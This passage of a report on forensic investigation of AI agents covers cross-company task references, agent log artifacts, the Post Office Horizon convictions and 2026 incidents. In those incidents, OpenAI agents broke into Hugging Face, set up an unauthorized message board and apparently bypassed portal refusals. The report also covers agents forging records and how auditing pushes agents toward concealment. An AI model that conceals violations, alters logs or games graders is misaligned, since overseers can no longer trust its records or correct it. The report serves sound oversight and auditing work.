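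The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the user's instruction not to buy anything under a particular task, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to that task. The order seems to conflict with the instruction, yet it could have come from another task in which the user allowed a purchase. Without a shared identifier, an investigator cannot tell from these records whether the purchase violated the instruction.

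The user's earlier permission makes the problem worse. Many websites let an application act for a user if it presents an access token, which the user may have approved weeks before. If the token allows purchases, the retailer accepts it. The retailer never sees the instruction not to buy this shirt, because that instruction stays with the agent's provider.

Luitel proposes a task reference, an identifier that is sent with every request and appears in each company's record. The provider would also turn the user's words into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and ask the user to approve them. It would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent, the task and the limits. Under the limit in this example, a retailer would check an attempted purchase against that record at checkout and refuse it. The provider would also keep the user's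 original words so that an investigator could check whether the limits matched them.

The task reference should contain no names or account numbers, but companies could still use it to connect a customer's activity across services. Luitel therefore recommends making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already creates records that can show which limits the user approved and what information each company received. It doesn't specify who bears the loss in a dispute, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them.

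US proposals also leave gaps. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026. Its initial work covers agents inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources, which often include shopping agents at a retailer's checkout.

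A shared task reference would turn the shirt dispute into a form of three-way matching. An investigator would retrieve the approved limits, the order and the charge under the same reference, and see that the limits allowed no purchase. The companies would have to keep their records for at least as long as a customer can dispute a charge. If the provider deleted the approved limits after 30 days and the customer complained after 40, the retailer and the payment service could still show that the purchase took place, but the check would return "undecidable" unless one of them had kept a copy of the limits.

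## Investigating a contradiction

When a check returns "rule broken", someone still has to find out why. A slow clock, a missing approval and an attacker can all produce the same contradictory entries, so the investigator has to look for the cause in other records. The work has five steps:

1. Preserve all the records, along with each machine's clock settings and software version.
2. Restate the broken rule with its assumptions, and identify the entries that break it.
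3. List the explanations that could produce those entries, including the harmless ones.
4. Find a record in which those explanations predict different things.
5. Report a finding no stronger than the evidence, and name the explanations that remain.

Investigators should list the possible explanations before searching for more evidence. An investigator who starts with one explanation tends to collect records that fit it, and many of those records would fit the other explanations equally well.

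### Which records survive

Some records disappear within hours. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared consecutive images to see which files had changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code. The table lists some of their findings.

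| Artifact | Contents | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning text that the model's provider returns | Deleting a session renames its transcript but leaves the file on disk |
| Runtime logs | Program events, including the start and end of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |
| List of subagent runs | Which helper agent did which task, and when | Depending on the settings, entries may go as soon as the run ends or after about an hour |
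| Configuration backups | Earlier settings and the time of each change | Several older versions remain |
| Memory files | Facts the agent has saved about its user and tasks | The current version remains, and the transcript may contain parts of older ones |
| Full prompt behind each decision | Everything the model could see at that moment | OpenClaw doesn't store it |

OpenClaw deletes old logs when it starts up or when someone changes its logging settings. An investigator who restarts the agent two days after an incident to see how it behaves could therefore erase the logs of that incident. Copying the disk first and experimenting on the copy avoids this.

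In the refund example, the investigator would copy the harness's record and the logs of the policy service, the payment gateway and the customer chat. They would also ask the model's provider to keep its copies of the model calls. Finally, they would record each machine's current clock error and save any log of clock corrections, because an administrator who notices a wrong clock will usually fix it and so remove the easiest evidence of the error.

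### What each explanation predicts

The table below uses the "denied yet executed" contradiction as its example. A clock error is more often the explanation when an effect seems to come before its request.

| Explanation | What it predicts in the other records |
|---|---|
| Software fault | Other runs of the same version contain the same contradiction, and replaying the logged inputs reproduces it |
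| Lost or duplicated entry | One writer's entry numbers have a gap or a repeat, and another writer's log has the missing entry or shows only one effect |
| Clock error | The same writer's other entries from that period are wrong by a similar amount |
| Legitimate override | Some system holds an approval for this exact action, from a person with the authority to give it, before the action ran |
| Another user of the account | The outside system shows a different machine or session, and the model never requested the action |
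| Misbehaving agent | The model requested the action again, or by another route, after it had received the denial, and no outsider's text told it to |
| Compromised agent | An outsider's instructions appear in what the model read, or the harness acted without a request from the model |
| Altered record | The entry differs from a backup, an outside copy or an earlier signed fingerprint |

More than one explanation in the table may be true at once. An attacker may alter a record after compromising the harness, and a software fault may let a misbehaving agent carry out an action that the policy service denied. Different explanations can also account for the same evidence. A harness that runs calls the model didn't request may be compromised, or it may have a bug that repeats old calls. Checking for the same behaviour in other runs of that harness version would help to distinguish the two.

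Missing evidence counts against an explanation only if the record would normally contain that evidence. For instance, if supervisors can also approve refunds elsewhere, a missing approval in the policy service's log is only weak evidence that nobody approved the refund.

A record is useful to the extent that the explanations disagree about it. Suppose the investigator considers only a clock error and an altered timestamp, and thinks the clock error 50 times as likely, since misconduct is rare. The gateway's other entries from that hour turn out to have correct times. Suppose this would happen in 1% of clock errors, namely those that last only a moment, and in 90% of alterations. The odds of clock error to alteration become

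(50 × 0.01) : (1 × 0.90) = 0.5 : 0.9

Alteration is now the more likely explanation, at about 64%. Investigators rarely have such exact numbers, but the calculation shows why they should check the gateway's other entries before interviewing anyone. Rereading the suspicious timestamp would leave the odds at 50 to 1, because it is expected under both explanations.

### The refund explained

In the refund example, the harness logged the request at 10:02:11, the policy service denied it at 10:02:12, and the tool log recorded success at 10:02:14. The gateway's timestamp is 10:02:10, and the agent told the customer there would be no refund.

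The investigator starts with "effect before request", which is a contradiction only if the two clocks agree to within a second. To test this, the investigator looks at 40 other refunds from the same morning. For each one, the harness logged when it sent the order and when it received the confirmation, and the refund must have happened between those times. The harness sent one order at 09:40:05.0 and received the confirmation at 09:40:05.6, but the gateway's timestamp for the refund is 09:40:01.7. The gateway's clock was therefore between 3.3 and 3.9 seconds slow. Suppose all 40 refunds fit a constant error of 3.4 to 3.6 seconds. The disputed refund then happened between 10:02:13.4 and 10:02:13.6, after the request, and the slow clock explains its early timestamp.

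The corrected time strengthens the evidence for "denied yet executed", since the refund now clearly follows the denial. But the authorization rule is reliable only if the log holds every approval. To check whether it does, the investigator asks the shop who else can approve refunds and learns that supervisors can use the support-desk system to override the policy service. The support-desk system sends its approvals straight to the harness. It has an approval for this refund at 10:02:13.0, with the same call identifier and amount. Its clock agrees with the harness's to within 0.1 seconds, so the approval came before the refund.

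One second is very little time for a person to read a denial and override it, so the investigator checks the approval. The supervisor's session began at 09:31 on the supervisor's own laptop, and the supervisor remembers watching the chat and having the refund open. The check now returns "rule kept". The policy service's record of the denial and the tool log's record of the refund were both correct. The false assumption was that one log held every approval, so the shop should send the support desk's approvals to the same place as the policy service's decisions.

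The third contradiction, "report against action", remains. The original record has no timestamp for the agent's message, but the chat service's log shows it arriving at 10:02:19. This rules out the possibility that the message was true when the agent wrote it, before the supervisor stepped in. The provider's copy of the model call shows that the model had already received both the denial and the successful result when it wrote the message, and it may have relied on the denial.

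The investigator can report: "At 10:02:19 the agent told the customer that the shop had refused the refund, although the model had received a result showing that the refund had succeeded. The records do not show why." Writing that the agent lied, or that the earlier denial confused it, would go beyond the evidence.

### The same entries with one fact changed

Now suppose the session that approved the refund came from the machine that runs the harness, not from the supervisor's laptop. The five original entries stay the same. The approval still has the right account, identifier, amount and time, and the check still returns "rule kept".

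The supervisor has no reason to log in from that machine and denies having approved anything. Something on the machine used the supervisor's account, which suggests compromise but does not yet prove it, because a misbehaving agent that had found the supervisor's password could have logged in the same way.

The provider's copies of the model calls can help distinguish between these explanations. If they show that the model never requested a login or a command that could perform one, the login came from the harness or another program on the machine. If the model did request one, the investigator should read what it had received beforehand. Instructions in the customer's message would suggest that an attacker steered the agent. Without such instructions, misbehaviour would be more likely. Meanwhile, the shop should block the supervisor's account and isolate the machine, since both remaining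 explanations justify these steps.

The report on the agent's false message should stay the same until some record connects the message to the login. The login may make the message look like part of a plan, but it doesn't change the evidence about the message.

### Linking an agent's transcript to its logs

OpenClaw records each tool call in a transcript and a runtime log. The transcript contains the call and its result, linked by a call identifier. The runtime log has entries for the start and end of the call, both with the same call identifier and a run identifier. An investigator can therefore match the two records exactly, without comparing times or wording.

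If a call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, Gruber and Hilgert treat the gap as a possible sign that someone tampered with the transcript. A call that ran normally leaves entries in both, so the transcript must have lost its entry or never received it. A call that appears only in the transcript is much weaker evidence of tampering, because OpenClaw's own cleanup removes runtime log entries after a day.

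Even the suspicious gap has harmless explanations. SWE-agent's saved records lacked some calls because of how the harness was designed, and OpenClaw might crash after writing one record but before writing the other. The investigator should look at which calls are missing. Gaps at the end of runs that crashed would suggest lost entries, whereas a single deletion command missing from the middle of an otherwise complete transcript would be harder to explain that way. The same harness also writes both records, so a match between them can't show that either is true.

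Labels inside the transcript can also mislead. When an OpenClaw agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that transcript might blame a person for those instructions. The main agent's transcript shows where they came from, because it contains the call that started the subagent.

Investigators of ordinary software often repeat an action to see whether it leaves the same traces, as in Cohen's proposal to rebuild a system and experiment on it. This works less well for agents. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. They give three reasons why identical requests can have different effects:

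- The model chooses its words and tools partly at random.
- The prompt includes memory files and other material that changes between runs.
- Outside services return different answers at different times.

Some traces were the same in every run, including configuration files, stored credentials and folder layout, but tool choices, reasoning text and memory entries varied. A missing scheduled task therefore doesn't show that the user never asked for a reminder, and a rerun that behaves well doesn't show that the original run did. Experiments can test what the harness does with a given call, but they give only weak evidence about which call the model would have made.

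The model's reasoning text is incomplete evidence of intent. OpenClaw saves only the reasoning text that the provider returns, which for several leading models is a summary. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they cite research showing that reasoning text often omits what influenced a model's answer. They suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate.

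The study covers one version of one assistant on one operating system, and it leaves out memory and network traffic. File locations and deletion times may already differ in newer versions, so an investigator should confirm them on the version that was running.

### Correct answers without evidence

An investigator can reach the right conclusion but cite records that do not establish it. This matters more as language models read more of the records. Yun, Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in 64 cases from AgentDojo's simulated bank (*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, 2026). For each action, the agents had noted which inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3".

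In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. The agent's note cited "in-3". A reader of the log can see that the account number appeared in the bill, but needs a table linking labels to records to know that "in-3" refers to the bill. Yun and colleagues call such a link a binding. They asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which record the agent had cited, first without the table and then with it. Sonnet correctly named the bill both times, but it was guessing until it had the table to support its answer.

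The question required the table in 28 of the 64 cases. The results for those cases were:

| Model | Table of labels | Supported answers | Correctly left open | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Missing | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Included | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Missing | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Included | 21 | 0 | 5 |

Luna's other two answers with the table were also wrong but did not claim an unsupported source. Twenty-two of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers matched the full record, as did 12 of Luna's 21. A test that scored only correctness would have credited all 34. Comparing the two models' answers would not have exposed the problem either, because in 11 cases both gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

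Even with the table included, each model still gave the wrong answer in 15 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, every time. For questions of this kind, a program should do the matching, and a model can help explain the result.

The cases come from only 13 tasks, and the researchers removed the tables themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. It also didn't test human investigators, but the distinction applies to anyone who writes a report. In the refund example, the finding that a supervisor approved the refund rests on an entry with the same call identifier. If the support desk had logged only "approved, $480", the investigator might still have guessed correctly that the entry was about this refund. But the investigator would have to report only that an approval for the same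 amount exists and that nothing links it to this refund.

Each statement in an investigator's report should therefore list the entries that support it, so another person can check the statement from those entries alone. Yun and colleagues also recommend recording which version of the evidence the investigator had. If the missing table turns up a week later, a reader can then see that the finding is supported now but was not when the investigator wrote it.

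### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office provides a serious warning about contradictory records. When the cash in a branch was less than the amount recorded in Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and often treated the shortfall as theft or false accounting. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

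When a branch's cash count did not match its Horizon balance, the possible explanations were theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault. Each should leave different evidence in other records. A software fault might also appear in other branches and in Fujitsu's records of known errors, whereas theft should leave some trace of where the money went. The Post Office had access to far more of these records than the subpostmasters did, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters without showing that any money had gone to them.

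A log can attribute an action to the wrong party, as happened at the Post Office branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire. In October 2012 a connection failed there during a transaction, and Horizon automatically reversed a bill payment as part of its recovery. The standard log extract attributed the reversal to the branch, but the subpostmaster denied making it. In 2013 a Post Office fraud analyst looked at fuller data from Fujitsu, saw that the system had generated the reversal, and was concerned that the standard extract did not make this clear. The user field recorded whose session the reversal belonged to but not what had caused it. Harnesses can create the same problem when they retry or undo an action under an agent's name.

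In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon in a civil case that more than 500 claimants had brought against the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew, and that these prosecutions were an abuse of the court's process. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

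English law had made such evidence easier to use. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had allowed computer evidence only if it met certain conditions. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, as the Post Office had wanted, and the repeal took effect in 2000 (Law Gazette). Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

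The accused can challenge the presumption, but whoever runs the system often holds the evidence of a fault. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably do so, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. Citing a letter from the minister, Lord Arbuthnot also listed countries with stricter requirements. For example, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts rely on a system's output only if it has met formal test protocols.

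Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament. When the Lords debated it, the presumption was still in force and the government had not published the new rules. The government has argued that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court, and that the Horizon convictions came from failures to investigate and disclose. That fairly describes what the Post Office did, but having to show that a system was reliable would also have given it a reason to look at the faults before going to court.

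Baroness Kidron asked, in remarks on Parallel Parliament, how people could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence. An employee whose company blamed them for an agent's payment would face the same problem. To test the company's account, they would need the harness's version history, a record of its known faults and the original logs, not just the extract that names them.

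### What investigators of OpenAI's agents could establish

Two investigations in 2026 show how much the available records limit a finding. The first concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July, by agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They had unusually good records:

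- about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission
- about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unsummarized reasoning
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct those, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that METR could test its method. To check how complete its transcripts were, METR chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that its set of agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board because parts of many transcripts were missing. Some parts were missing because the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran, had been reset. Agents had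 also communicated through other services, which the board's records did not cover.

METR found no case in which an agent had successfully changed the board's records or edited a transcript after the fact, but it could not rule this out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it, and METR did not have the transcripts from that period. METR thought serious alteration of the board was unlikely, but presented this as a judgment and not as something it could prove.

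The investigation also depended on other agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These analysis agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent's summary of an attempted attack did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious. METR warns that its impressions of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable, or may exaggerate how well the agents worked together. It also could not rule out that the analysis agents deliberately deceived it, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

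METR is accordingly cautious about motive, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the program that scored them. OpenAI initially said that they broke in to steal the solutions to their tests, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The break-in fits both accounts, so METR needed the agents' messages and reasoning to choose between them. The article also reports that METR proposed that AI companies log every such incident and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

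The second investigation had much less evidence to draw on because it used only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work by the security company Asymmetric Security. The company traced activity between March and September that reports had attributed to OpenAI's agents and that involved Australian government websites and other organisations. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research, such as finding health statistics. The records show that the agents reached test versions of several websites, where the data was already public as far as the investigators knew. The records also show requests for files that might have exposed private information, but no evidence that the requests to one climate website succeeded.

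Some records were erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data. An attempt recorded in a public archive shows that someone sent a request, but the reply may be only in the website's own logs. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) adds that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had meant to cover anything up. The headline is stronger than that finding, because the fact that a record is missing doesn't show why it is missing.

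Even the claim that an OpenAI agent had bypassed protections on a Medicare statistics portal was disputed. Australia's prime minister said the agent had got around repeated refusals and reached non-public files. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the portal's code directed its statistics service to an address that required no login, so the agent may only have followed the site's own directions.

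These explanations would leave different traces in the activity logs. If the agent got around a block, the log should show refused requests followed by a different kind of request that succeeded. If it followed the site's directions, the successful request should go to the address given in the portal's code. Both could be true, since the agent might have been refused several times and then found the open address in the code. When Martin reported on 25 September, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the logs.

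## Which misbehaving or compromised agents the checks can catch

Nobody could establish what the agent did at the Medicare portal without the portal's activity logs. Other misconduct also leaves contradictions only in certain records, and which records those are depends on whether the agent, its harness or the company that runs it is at fault.

### Five cases and the records they need

| Case | Contradiction that may appear | Record that must exist | What can still go unnoticed |
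|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agent | Its report differs from what happened | Tool outputs, or the final state of the system it worked on | Mistakes that it reports accurately |
| Agent exceeding its permissions | An action ran after a denial or without a grant | A complete log of approvals, and a record of what ran | Misuse of the permissions it has |
| Agent steered by planted instructions | An action conflicts with limits the user approved | The user's limits in a form a program can check, and the arguments of each call | Harmful actions within those limits |
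| Compromised harness | The harness's record differs from an outside record | A record the harness cannot alter, such as a payment gateway's log | Actions by routes the outside record does not cover |
| Dishonest operator | Two signed histories conflict, or the operator's log lacks an action that another company recorded | Signed commitments or logs held by parties the operator does not control | Actions that only the operator recorded |

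Careless agents are the easiest to catch because they aren't hiding anything, and the system they worked on usually shows what happened. *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, describes several agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted their reports.

An agent that follows planted instructions is harder to catch, because it may never exceed its permissions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an imaginary agent that matches orders, deliveries and invoices, and four ways its work could go wrong:

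- A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that stop the agent from reporting a mismatch.
- A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with different payee details.
- The operator edits the log of mismatches afterwards.
- The agent conspires with a second agent that audits it.

A second agent adds no assurance if it uses the same family of models and the same connections, and reads the provider's own logs. An outside firm with a different model and fixed matching rules would always catch the duplicate invoice. It would also catch the edited log, which would no longer match its earlier fingerprints. But it might miss the effect of the hidden instructions. These conclusions come from analysing how each audit works, not from an experiment.

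### Harmful actions that contradict nothing

The checks cannot catch a harmful action if the agent has permission for it and the log records it truthfully, because the records contain no contradiction. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel was damaged, and the agent refunds $480. The policy service approves the refund, the gateway pays it once, and the agent tells the customer that it has been paid. The pairing, authorization, state, quantity and uniqueness rules all return "rule kept", and an outside record would only confirm that the log is accurate.

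Agents can also cause this kind of harm without an outsider's influence. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year and were told to maximize profits. Some agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices, though their instructions neither told them to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. An agent with permission to edit a program could sabotage it and leave a truthful record of every edit.

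More rules can shrink this blind spot. The rule "every valid refund request leads to a payment within seven days" would expose withheld refunds if the chat service kept the requests and someone had defined "valid". It is much harder to write a rule that separates a fair price from a collusive one. A person or another model would have to read the agent's messages and judge what it was doing. A truthful log helps with that, even though the consistency checks find no contradictions in it.

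### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues prove that even the best check cannot settle some claims about agents from the available records. In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change those records.

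A check is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. Now take two possible histories, h₁ and h₂. The claim "every email had an approval" is true in h₁ and false in h₂, but both leave the same records. If R(h) stands for the records of a history and V for the verdict that the check gives on them, then

R(h₁) = R(h₂), and therefore V(R(h₁)) = V(R(h₂))

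The check has to give the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for h₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong for h₁, so a sound check must return "undecidable".

For example, suppose that in h₁ the agent sends two emails, both with approvals. In h₂ it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both histories, and a hash chain or signature wouldn't reveal the omission because the third email was never in the log. The mail gateway's log distinguishes the two histories, since it contains two emails in h₁ and three in h₂.

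Refuting a claim therefore takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the gateway shows that the agent sent the third email, and a complete approval log has no approval for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. The auditor can return "contradicted" even if many other records are missing.

To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every possible violation. Suppose an unapproved email could be sent without changing any independent record. The audited party could leave that email out of its own log, and the records would then be the same whether the claim was true or false, so no sound check could return "supported". Support therefore requires records that the audited party doesn't write and that would show any violation. The same is true of approvals. If the only evidence that a person approved an email is the agent's own log, the agent could have written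 the same log without any approval.

Independent records are necessary but may not be enough, since an email could leave by a route that avoids the gateway. The assumption that nobody invents actions is weaker for some claims than for others. An operator gains nothing by inventing a record of an unapproved email, but an invented test would support the claim that "the agent tests every change", so an auditor checking that claim also needs independent evidence that the tests ran.

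The proof by Zhao and colleagues concerns what can be decided with certainty. They leave aside methods like those of financial auditors, who accept some risk of error and often examine only a sample. An "undecidable" verdict therefore doesn't mean that a violation is as likely as not.

### The external-email case

The same paper applies the argument to an imaginary firm that states, "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't specify a period, a policy or the records that would settle it. The paper replaces it with a claim that an auditor can check: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had already approved a grant that named the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

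The agent logs what it sends, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs the deliveries. The table shows how the verdict changes with the evidence.

| Evidence | Finding for this email | Claim about March |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which allow it to email any address after an approval step | None, because settings don't record emails | Undecidable |
| First email: a person approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the matching attachment at 10:02:15 | Policy kept | Undecidable until the auditor has matched every other email |
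| Second email: the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant | Policy broken | Contradicted |
| Third email: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable | Not supported by this email |

The second email alone refutes the claim for the whole month, because the firm's policy required a grant and there was none. The user may still have meant to send the email, and may well have clicked "confirm".

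The auditor should not report the third email as a violation, because the lost log may have contained a grant for it. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure. The extra email described earlier, which is missing from the agent's signed log, is also undecidable.

The rewritten claim is also narrower than the firm's original. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The original could therefore be false even if the auditor found full support for the rewritten version.

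### How hard it is to forge consistent records

An attacker who can alter several records has to make them all agree. Freiling and Hösch (2018), in *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, tested how hard this is. They gave 13 students with basic forensic training a copy of a Linux disk. The students could change anything on the disk, and had to make it look as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures at a certain time in the past. Afterwards, 11 of the students each examined a disk and decided whether it was a forgery or the record of a real visit.

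The students correctly identified all six forgeries and four of the five originals. Forging a disk took between 2 and 21 hours, averaging almost nine, and detecting a forgery consistently took less time than making it. In a second round, the students could alter the disk only through a program that the researchers ran for them. This made forgeries harder to make and easier to detect, and the students classified all six disks correctly.

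The one false accusation came from a student who spent a long time on an original disk. In *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, a talk about the study, Hösch explains that the student found log entries showing that time synchronization was off and concluded that this could not happen on a normal disk. The researchers never found out why the entries were there, but they knew nobody had tampered with the disk.

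Later experiments used the same design with other tasks. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard*, asked students to add a false network connection to a copy of a computer's working memory. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, asked students to remove traces of a website visit.

| Task | Who examined the copies | Forgeries detected | Originals recognized |
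|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add a network connection | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add a network connection | Teams of professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Remove a website visit, clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Remove a website visit, clearer instructions | Teams of professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

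In two of the three removal tests, examiners missed more than a third of the forgeries. In the last one, the professionals also wrongly judged 17 of the 47 originals to be forgeries. The researchers had problems running the tests, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the results fit the finding that people and models often overlook missing entries in agents' records.

Many forgeries failed because the forger changed one record and forgot another. One student altered the times in the list of typed commands but not the start time of the program that ran them. Forging can also leave new traces, as it did when the students tried to swap an email and a download.

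The more records an event affects, the more likely a forger is to get at least one wrong. If an event affects 20 records and a forger gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be right only about 12% of the time. But a forger who gets each one right 99.9% of the time will get all 20 right about 98% of the time.

A capable agent may be closer to the second forger than to the students, who had little practice and worked on the task only part-time. An agent may know the record formats better and work faster. It may also have fewer records to change, because a harness often keeps a single log, while an ordinary computer leaves traces in many places. The examiners in the first experiment also knew that about half the disks were forgeries. An investigator who expects almost every record to be genuine will probably look less closely.

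An agent's skill at forgery matters much less if it can't alter one of the records. Agents have falsified their own transcripts in tests and in incidents, so the checks must include a record that the agent can't change.

### How auditing can lead to better concealment

An agent that knows about a check may respond by hiding its misconduct. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and how much effort to put into concealment. They predict that more auditing deters some violations and leads agents to hide the rest better. Auditors may then catch a smaller share of the violations that remain.

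Suppose the penalty for a violation is 20 points. An audit always detects an open violation. An agent loses 3 points by hiding a violation, but hiding it lowers the chance that an audit detects it to 20%. One agent would gain 4 points from a violation and another would gain 10.

| Share of runs audited | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a hidden violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 points |
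| 40% | 8 points | 1.6 + 3 = 4.6 points |

When auditors check 10% of runs, both agents violate openly, and each has a 10% chance of getting caught. At 40%, the first agent stops, because it would lose more than the 4 points it gains even if it hid the violation. The second agent still gains overall by hiding the violation, and its chance of getting caught falls from 10% to 8% (40% × 20%).

A penalty above 87.5 points would deter the second agent too. But if hiding the violation removed all the evidence, this agent would gain 10 − 3 = 7 points whatever the penalty. According to Gans and Holden, rare audits can deter every type of agent only under three conditions:

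- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out beforehand which runs the auditors will check.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

An outside record helps with the first condition, which Gans and Holden conclude was met in the break-in at Hugging Face because evidence of the main violation survived. The other two conditions were not met. The agents expected disqualification at worst, and the grader was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. No OpenAI model had solved most of the tasks they discussed, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than giving up. This would have been different if stopping had earned some credit.

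*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) similarly concludes about the same incident that a more credible check on how agents obtained their answers gives them more reason to tamper with the evidence. Both analyses are theoretical, and a real agent may not weigh penalties as the models assume. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty does not necessarily change which action an agent prefers.

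More monitoring can also fail because people must review what it flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator whose staff must review every case that an AI system flags. If the regulator invests only partly in such monitoring, it can create a backlog instead of deterrence.

These models make a falling number of alarms hard to interpret. If a shop introduces a new check and finds fewer contradictions the next month, its agents may be breaking fewer rules or hiding more. The shop should also count missing entries and "undecidable" verdicts. If those rise as contradictions fall, concealment becomes more likely, although a logging fault could have the same effect.

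### Testing a checker with planted faults

A company can measure a checker by giving it records with known faults:

1. Collect complete records of test runs, including the outside records, so that the correct verdicts are known.
2. Plant one fault in each of many copies. Remove an entry to create an omission, or add an action that never happened to create a fabrication. For a permission breach, run an unapproved action in a test environment, because a breach changes what happened as well as what the log contains.
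3. Delete a needed field or a whole log from other copies, so that the right answer is "undecidable".
4. Include unaltered records, especially of harmless events that resemble faults, such as retries and late approvals.
5. Score each kind of fault separately and compare the results with a trivial rule, such as "flag everything".

Zhao and colleagues propose a similar test of their own method but have not run it. They would also count false "contradicted" verdicts and the time each check takes.

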